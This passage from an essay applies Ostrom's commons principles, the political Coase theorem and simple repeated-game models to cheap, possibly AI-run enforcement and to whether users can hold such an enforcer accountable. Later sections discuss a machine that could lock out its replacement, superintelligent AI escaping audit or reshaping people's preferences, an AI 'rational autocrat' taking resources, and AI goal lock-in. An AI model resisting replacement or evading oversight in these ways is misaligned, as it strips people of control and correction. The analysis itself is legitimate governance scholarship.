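Principle 7 mattered here too. Under a 1976 law, only individuals and legal persons could hold water rights in the Philippines. The federation became a corporation in 1978, with the heads of the nine associations as its directors, so that it could hold the rights in its own name. If a ministry had held the rights, it could have sent more water to the lower fields, and nearly costless enforcement would have made that easier. Harvests might have risen, but the members would have lost a division of water they thought fair.

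### What participation is for

Most of the experiments treat participation as a way to get people to obey. If that is its only purpose, free and accurate enforcement makes participation as unnecessary as patrols. The Colombian villagers would have kept to the one-month limit, whoever had set it, if they had been certain to be fined for breaking it.

Effort that nobody can compel could remain a reason to let users help make the rules. A commons depends on such effort less than one might think. When the Philippine work teams rebuild the dam, they divide it into seven sections so that each team can see the others' progress, and they compete to finish. A machine could measure that progress even better. But an enforcer can demand only what a rule describes, and no rule can require a farmer to notice a weak spot that nobody expected or to suggest a better way of weaving the mats.

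It is unclear whether having a say makes people try harder. In 2014, Mellizo, Carpenter and Matthews reported that people who had voted on how they would be paid worked harder at a laboratory task than people who had no vote, even after allowing for the pay scheme. The task experiment in *The Democracy Effect* found no such effect. The question would hardly matter if machines also built the dam, though that would reduce production costs, not transaction costs.

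Participation also shows what users want and gives them some protection against whoever controls the enforcer. Anyone who would keep principle 3 even with a well-informed and trustworthy enforcer must believe that taking part is valuable in itself.

### Equality, consent and practice

The philosopher Thomas Christiano defends such a view in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008). He argues that everyone's interests matter equally, and that people should be able to see that their society treats them as equals. But even well-meaning people disagree about what equal treatment requires, and they tend to judge by their own interests and experience. If one person settled these disagreements, the others could reasonably object that he was putting his judgement above theirs. When everyone has an equal say, people who dislike the result can still see that the procedure treated them as equals.

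A superintelligence would weaken part of this argument, because it might be much less biased than any villager and able to prove it. But two farmers could agree on every fact about the river and still disagree about whether water should go to those who work most or those who need it most. If the superintelligence chose one answer, the farmer who favored the other could still complain that his view had counted for nothing.

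Christiano's argument also requires more than principle 3 does. In the Philippine associations, votes come with shares in the land, so landless neighbours have no vote. On the federation's board, the head of an association with 20 members has a seat, and so does the head of one with 73.

Another argument is that nobody should have to live under a rule without consenting to it. This is hard to satisfy, since a majority vote overrides the minority, and children inherit rules their parents made. Some of the Philippine associations make new members sign an agreement to accept the by-laws, but a landless farmer can hardly refuse. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff argued in *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970) that only a unanimous direct democracy could reconcile authority with personal freedom. He proposed attaching voting machines to television sets so that a whole country could vote on its laws.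 Cheap communication strengthens this argument because it removes the objection that asking everyone takes too long. But requiring everyone to agree also gives each user a veto, which they can use to hold out for better terms.

The philosopher Richard Arneson denies that people have a basic right to a say. In *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004), he argues that a vote is a share of power over other people, and that nobody is entitled to such power unless giving it to them leads to morally better results. On this view, the villagers would have no complaint about losing their votes if a machine's rules produced fairer and better outcomes than their own. Arneson thinks questions about what is fair can have right answers, even if the villagers disagree about them.

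Arneson seems clearly right when the question is how much grazing a meadow can bear, because a herder who is wrong about the grass gains nothing by outvoting someone who knows better. How to divide the water is a harder question. If a division is good partly because the farmers think it fair, even a machine designed only to get the best results would have to ask them what they think. But it could do so without letting them overrule it, and the real disagreement between Arneson and Christiano is over whether that would wrong the farmers.

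People may also need practice at governing themselves. Alexis de Tocqueville, who toured the United States in the 1830s, compared the local institutions he saw there to primary schools, because they taught people to use their freedom. He feared a mild government that would look after people's needs so thoroughly that they never grew up. Vincent Ostrom, a political scientist and Elinor Ostrom's husband, took up this worry in *The Meaning of Democracy and the Vulnerability of Democracies* (1997), arguing that a democracy depends on citizens who know how to solve problems together, and that each generation has to learn this for itself.

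The evidence that participation teaches such skills is mixed. A randomised trial of a village development programme in Sierra Leone found short-run improvements in local public goods and the economy, but no lasting change in how villagers made decisions or acted together. In another experiment, groups whose first attempt at regulation failed tended to keep their early misunderstandings unless a facilitator helped them discuss what penalties were for. A machine could be good at facilitating such discussions. However, one programme or a few hours in a laboratory may teach much less than a lifetime of village meetings.

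Jon Elster has argued that people learn from politics only if they take part for some other reason. Farmers who argue about water because their harvest depends on it may become good at arguing. If they knew that a machine would set the right rule whatever they concluded, they would probably stop coming to meetings. To keep getting that practice, they would need to make some real decisions themselves and be free to get them wrong.

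### The hours a machine can't save

A machine could arrange meetings, draft proposals and count votes for almost nothing, but people would still need as much time to make up their own minds and listen to one another. Econlib's *Self-Governance As Co-Production of Rules* points out that people may spend a lot of time and effort seeking consensus and still fail, because some values can't be reconciled.

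The time needed to hear everyone rises very quickly with the size of the group. In 1980 the Bacarra-Vintar federation had 431 shareholders. If each spoke for five minutes about a new rule, the meeting would last 36 hours. If they all stayed to listen, the meeting would take more than 1,900 eight-hour working days in total, about an eighth of their yearly labour for the federation. Ten farmers on a side canal could hear one another out in 50 minutes. This reason for nested levels would remain even if bargaining were free, as long as people did the listening themselves.

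Users could instead send AI agents to deliberate for them. This would preserve only some of the value of taking part. Agents of equal ability could give every user an equal say, provided that each user could instruct his own agent and check what it had done, and that the wealthy could not buy more persuasive ones. But consent would mean less, since a farmer might learn only afterwards what he had agreed to. He would also get almost no practice at governing.

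Christiano has argued that citizens should choose a society's aims and can leave most of the means to experts. Similarly, the farmers could decide whether to allocate water by labour or need, then let a machine work out the schedule. A machine can also help people choose aims. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues tested an AI mediator that drafts a group statement from people's written opinions and revises it after they criticise it. Participants tended to prefer its statements to those of human mediators. They still had to form opinions and judge the drafts, so they kept much of what Christiano and Tocqueville value while spending less time in meetings.

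Experiments could test whether people would cooperate as well under rules their software agents had chosen as under rules they had chosen themselves. Researchers could repeat Dal Bó and colleagues' game, with software casting each player's vote after asking the player a few questions. Among players whose agents had backed the fine, the cooperation rate might stay near the 82 per cent found among people who had voted for it themselves, or fall towards the 58 per cent found among those who had it imposed on them.

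## Holding the enforcer to its promises

Users who leave enforcement to a machine have to trust whoever controls it to enforce only the rules the users chose. Two of Ostrom's principles protect them if that trust is misplaced. Principle 4 makes monitors accountable to the users, and principle 7 keeps governments from overriding the users' institutions.

Cheap enforcement can make both more necessary, because the cost of enforcing rules has often protected users from the people who govern them. Villagers in Dhulikhel, for example, could ignore the municipality's ban on harvesting because nobody stopped them. If enforcement had cost nothing, they would have had to obey a bad rule.

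### Why nobody can enforce a deal with the strongest party

Coase's reasoning seems to apply to rulers as well as ranchers. Suppose a ruler can sell the timber in a village's forest for 30, while the standing forest is worth 100 to the villagers. They could pay him 50 to leave it alone, and both sides would gain. According to the political Coase theorem, if there are no transaction costs, people will always agree on efficient policies, and the distribution of power will affect only who ends up richer.

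The economist Daron Acemoglu explains why such deals fail in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003). In the forest example, the villagers pay now and the ruler is supposed to leave the trees alone afterwards. Once he has their 50, he can sell the timber as well and make 80. A rancher who cheated a farmer like this would end up in court, but the ruler controls the courts. If the villagers foresee this, they keep their money and he sells the forest.

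Paying the enforcer afterwards doesn't help, because if he can force the villagers to hand over the 50 they promised, he can also take 50 without sparing the forest. He could make his promise believable by giving up his power, but then nobody could force the villagers to pay him. Acemoglu concludes that people with political power can't bind themselves, because no outside body is strong enough to hold them to an agreement.

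Even if the ruler and the villagers understood each other perfectly and could draw up their contract for free, the villagers would still need a way to hold the ruler to it. Free enforcement would not give them one if the ruler controlled it. A machine that lets the ruler fine any herder at no cost makes it cheaper to enforce rules on the users, but not to enforce a promise made to them.

*The Political Coase Theorem* reports a laboratory experiment that supports this account. Players reached better outcomes for the group when they had more ways to commit themselves. This was true even when some players could commit themselves more than others, and even when committing required a shift of power.

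### Why rulers made concessions

Rulers have nevertheless kept many promises to their subjects. Levi argues in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) that they do this to raise revenue more easily. Collecting taxes by force takes soldiers and inspectors, and people hide what they own. Willing taxpayers need much less watching, so rulers accept limits on their power in return for what Levi calls "quasi-voluntary compliance."

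Levi compares England with France. Medieval English kings had less bargaining power than French kings and had to give Parliament more say over taxes. In the long run this helped them raise more money, because taxpayers could use Parliament to agree on terms and check that others were keeping to them.

According to *Collective Action in the Evolution of Pre-Modern States*, this kind of theory predicts that rulers will provide few public goods, rely more on coercion and escape accountability when taxpayers have little to bargain with. An enforcer that could collect whatever it wanted at no cost would put everybody in that position.

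Rulers with few formal limits have not always taken as much as they could. China's Qing emperors taxed more lightly than the leading states of western Europe, although they had stronger rights over people and property. They may have done so partly because they feared rebellion, which a ruler with perfect enforcement would not need to fear. Religious belief and popular movements have also helped establish rights, so not all rights would disappear if coercion became free, but rulers would lose one of their main reasons for granting them.

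### What consent adds to the power to punish

Baldassarri and Grossman (2011), in *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans*, report an experiment in Uganda that measured how much more a monitor can achieve when people have chosen him. They compared groups with no monitor, a monitor picked by lottery and a monitor elected by secret ballot. Grossman (2011), in *Essays on Leadership Selection and Public Goods Provision in Self-Help Organizations*, describes the experiment in more detail.

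The 1,543 players belonged to 50 farmer associations and played in groups of about ten. In each of six rounds, a player received 10 coins, worth about half a day's wage, and decided how many to put into a common fund. The researchers doubled the fund and shared it equally among the players. From the third round on, a monitor could spend one of his own coins to take three from a player whose contribution he thought too small. He had no share in the fund, so he gained nothing by making people contribute.

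| | Lottery | Election |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions compared with groups that had no monitor | +15.0% | +25.4% |
| Increase in a player's next contribution after a fine | 0.57 coins | almost 1 coin |
| Players fined in the third round | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Players fined in the last round | 1.5 | 1.6 |

Elected monitors had the same power as randomly selected ones and used it about equally often, but their groups contributed 9 per cent more. Most of this gap was already present in the third round, before any monitor had fined anyone. Voters tended to choose wealthier and better-educated men, but these characteristics did not predict how much a group contributed. When Grossman compared groups with similar contributions, he found only weak evidence that elected monitors set a stricter standard. He concludes that players deferred more to a monitor they had chosen.

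The experiment tests consent but not accountability, because no monitor faced another vote. The penalties were also weak. A player who kept all 10 coins instead of contributing them gained about 8 and risked losing 3. As in Dal Bó and colleagues' voting game, consent would have added little if the automatic fine had been large enough.

Outside the laboratory, coffee farmers who knew how their association elected its manager were about 12 percentage points more likely to sell their coffee through it. This evidence is weaker, because farmers who sell through an association have more reason to learn how it works.

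Consent may also matter less among people with close ties. In *Endogenous Institutions*, Iacobelli and Singh (2022) ran a similar game with groups of three in 19 Nepali villages. Letting players choose their monitoring raised cooperation by up to 22 per cent compared with imposing it, but only in groups without close ties. Close groups were 40 percentage points less likely to want any monitor.

In *An Experimental Investigation of Electoral Delegation and the Provision of Public Goods*, Hamman, Weber and Woon tested accountability more directly by letting groups replace their leaders. Players elected cooperative leaders and voted out those who did not make everyone contribute fully. But in some groups a bare majority used its leader to exploit the other players, so a monitor accountable to the users may in practice be accountable only to a majority of them.

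How users pay a monitor also matters. *Punishment* reports an experiment in Liberia in which penalties from leaders increased cooperation only if the leaders received a flat fee and did not profit from punishing. Spanish irrigators let their guards keep part of the fines, which kept the guards alert but also gave them a reason to accuse innocent people. With a free sensor, users would not need to reward anyone for staying alert, so they could pay its operator a flat fee, which would make accountability easier in this respect.

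### When a promise is worth keeping

A simple repeated game, with invented figures, illustrates how much a ruler's reason to keep promises depends on needing willing subjects. Suppose a meadow earns its herders 50 a season, and an enforcer too strong for them to punish has promised to take only 10. It could seize all 50, but the herders would then sell their cows, and it would get nothing in later seasons.

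Let g be the one-time gain from breaking the promise, here 50 − 10 = 40. Let r be what the users can withhold in every later season, here 10. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the enforcer gives to next season's income compared with this season's. Losing r in every later season costs it r × (d + d² + d³ + …), which equals r × d/(1 − d). It therefore keeps its promise if

g ≤ r × d/(1 − d)

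If d is 0.9, the right-hand side is 10 × 9 = 90. This is more than 40, so the enforcer keeps its promise.

If the enforcer gets better at making unwilling herders work, it can still seize 50 at once, but it no longer loses its whole income afterwards.

| What it can collect each season after breaking its promise | r | Value of the lost income if d is 0.9 | Does it keep its promise? | Lowest d at which it would |
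|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | Yes | 0.80 |
| 5 | 5 | 45 | Yes | 0.89 |
| 8 | 2 | 18 | No | 0.95 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | No | 0.9975 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | No | None |

A very patient enforcer might keep its promise even if the users could withhold only a little. But once r reaches zero, patience no longer helps. If the enforcer could collect more than 10 from unwilling herders, it would gain every season by breaking its promise.

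Accountability can replace the restraint that is lost when the enforcer no longer needs the herders' goodwill. If the herders can dismiss the enforcer, it still stands to lose its 10 a season. Principle 4 therefore matters more as enforcement gets cheaper. So does principle 7, since a government that no longer needs villagers' cooperation to police a forest has less reason to respect their rules.

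People can dismiss an enforcer only if it can't resist. Herders could easily replace the private arbitrator in Ostrom's game, who has no power except what they give him. A machine that controls every gate might lock out its replacement. The herders could try to prevent this by building gates that stop responding to the machine unless the village assembly renews its authority each season. They would have to do so before giving it control, because afterwards the machine would be the strongest party and could block the new limit.

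### Would transparency be enough?

Krier acknowledges that the political Coase theorem's problem applies to his proposal for bargaining through AI agents, and offers two replies. First, a ruler would suffer politically for stealing things whose prices and owners were on public record. Second, AI could audit public spending, watch for signs that companies had captured their regulators, and detect corruption.

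Both measures make the herders more likely to notice a broken promise. If they notice with probability p, the enforcer's expected loss becomes p × r × d/(1 − d). In the first row of the table, where the full loss is 90, an enforcer that expects to escape notice 60 per cent of the time faces an expected loss of 36 and breaks its promise. An audit that catches every breach raises the expected loss to 90, so the enforcer keeps its promise. Public records may also increase r, because herders who all learn of a breach at once can more easily act together in refusing to cooperate.

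But, as with the forest alerts, noticing a breach is useless if nobody can respond. Krier also expects the state to become gradually automated, so a ruler would need fewer officials, police officers and soldiers who might refuse an order. Suppose automation raises p from 0.5 to 1 but reduces r from 10 to 2. With d at 0.9, the expected loss falls from 45 to 18, and a ruler who used to keep his promise now breaks it, even though the auditors will see the breach. Transparency therefore has to be combined with some power to respond that automation does not remove.

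Auditing might also fail. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, calls an economy superintelligent if, on at least one class of tasks that matters to its governing institutions, some AI far exceeds their ability to verify and respond to what it does. If enforcement were such a task, p could be low however much data the enforcer published. Perrier also warns that such systems could change what people want. An enforcer might then persuade the herders that breaking its promise was fair.

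Krier could reply that the auditors would use AI too, which would increase the institutions' capacity. That seems right as long as somebody other than the enforcer controls the auditing systems, because a ministry that runs both enforcement and auditing can switch the audit off.

### An enforcer that still wants something

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, is more optimistic about an AI too strong for anyone to punish. Thompson assumes the AI cares nothing for people and wants a resource they own, such as zinc. It may hold back if people can move to the territory of a rival AI. If they can't leave, it may take only part of what they produce each year, because taking everything would leave them no reason to produce more. Thompson's condition for this second case is the same as the one in the meadow game, apart from notation.

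A third kind of restraint works even if the AI expects to deal with people only once. People can produce just enough for themselves until the AI pays in advance for more. This avoids Acemoglu's problem by making the stronger party perform first. If the zinc is worth 10 to the AI and leaving people alone is worth 7, the AI will pay in advance as long as it values zinc delivered later at least 70 per cent as much as zinc delivered now.

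Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it could back itself up and would have no natural lifespan. Some safety researchers have proposed training AI to care only about the near future, but this could backfire by making the AI less patient and giving it more reason to seize what it can immediately.

All these forms of restraint require people to have something that the AI wants and can't easily make itself or force them to provide. Thompson argues that people would have this, since even an AI that was better than them at everything might prefer to spend its time on harder work. But if machines could mine zinc for less than it costs to feed a miner, people would lose this bargaining power.

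Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect. He suggests people might bribe it to stop, provided the deal was easy enough to define and enforce. But nobody could enforce that deal on the AI, which is the difficulty Acemoglu identified.

Even when the condition holds, people might not like the result. Thompson calls the patient AI a "rational autocrat". It would set its own tax rate, and might accept a fixed limit on what it took, but only if the limit led people to produce more. Herders who wanted a say in how the meadow was run would get one only if that raised the AI's income.

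Users have sometimes outlasted a bad ruler. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AI could make that impossible. Human rulers die, and their successors want different things. An institution run by AI could store exact copies of its goals, correct any errors by comparing the copies, and keep pursuing those goals for millions of years.

The same technology could help a ruler make a believable promise. He and the villagers could build a system that would protect the forest even against him, which would supply the outside enforcer missing from Acemoglu's account. They would have to check the system thoroughly before giving it that power. They would also be stuck with any mistake in the agreement, such as a felling limit that became ruinous when the climate grew drier.

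### If the enforcer is benevolent

Suppose instead that the enforcer wants the herders to prosper, and the herders know this. It would then gain nothing by breaking its promise, so g would be zero, and it would keep its word even if r were also zero. The herders would not need to hold it accountable to be treated well, as long as its motives never changed.

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that people are free only if nobody has uncontrolled power over them. A slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because he does as he likes only with the master's permission. In *Just Freedom* (2014), Pettit gives the example of Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband indulges her in almost everything, but he could forbid any of it. Herders would be in a similar position even under a benevolent enforcer.

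Pettit considers enforcement compatible with freedom if the people subject to it share control over it equally. On this account, principle 4 would have a purpose even if the enforcer were perfect.

Other philosophers deny that harmless power wrongs anyone. In *The Quality of Freedom* (2003), Matthew Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could easily dominate his neighbours but hates the idea and goes to live alone in a cave. Kramer argues that the giant's strength doesn't make his neighbours less free if he is very unlikely to use it. Real slaves could never be so sure of their safety, since a kind master's mood might change, or he might die and leave them to a cruel heir. This could explain why Pettit's example is so persuasive.

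Another objection, made by Thomas Simpson in 2017, is that any large enough group of neighbours could overpower one person if they all chose to, so nobody can be completely free of such power. A village that controlled its own enforcer could likewise turn it on an unpopular herder.

Kramer's giant leaves his neighbours to run their own lives, but an enforcer would decide every day who may graze. A herder who thought it had misjudged him could only ask it to reconsider. That lack of recourse seems a reasonable thing to complain about even if the enforcer is kind, though the complaint is much less serious than it would be if the enforcer were cruel.

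In practice, the herders would also have to judge how likely they were to be wrong about the enforcer's motives. Suppose that having the power to dismiss the enforcer loses them an average of 2 a season, because they sometimes dismiss a good one by mistake, and that they would lose 40 a season under a bad one they could not dismiss. The power is then worth having if the chance of a bad enforcer is above 5 per cent. If they had good evidence that the chance was only 1 per cent, Kramer's argument would give them no reason to keep the power, but Pettit's would.
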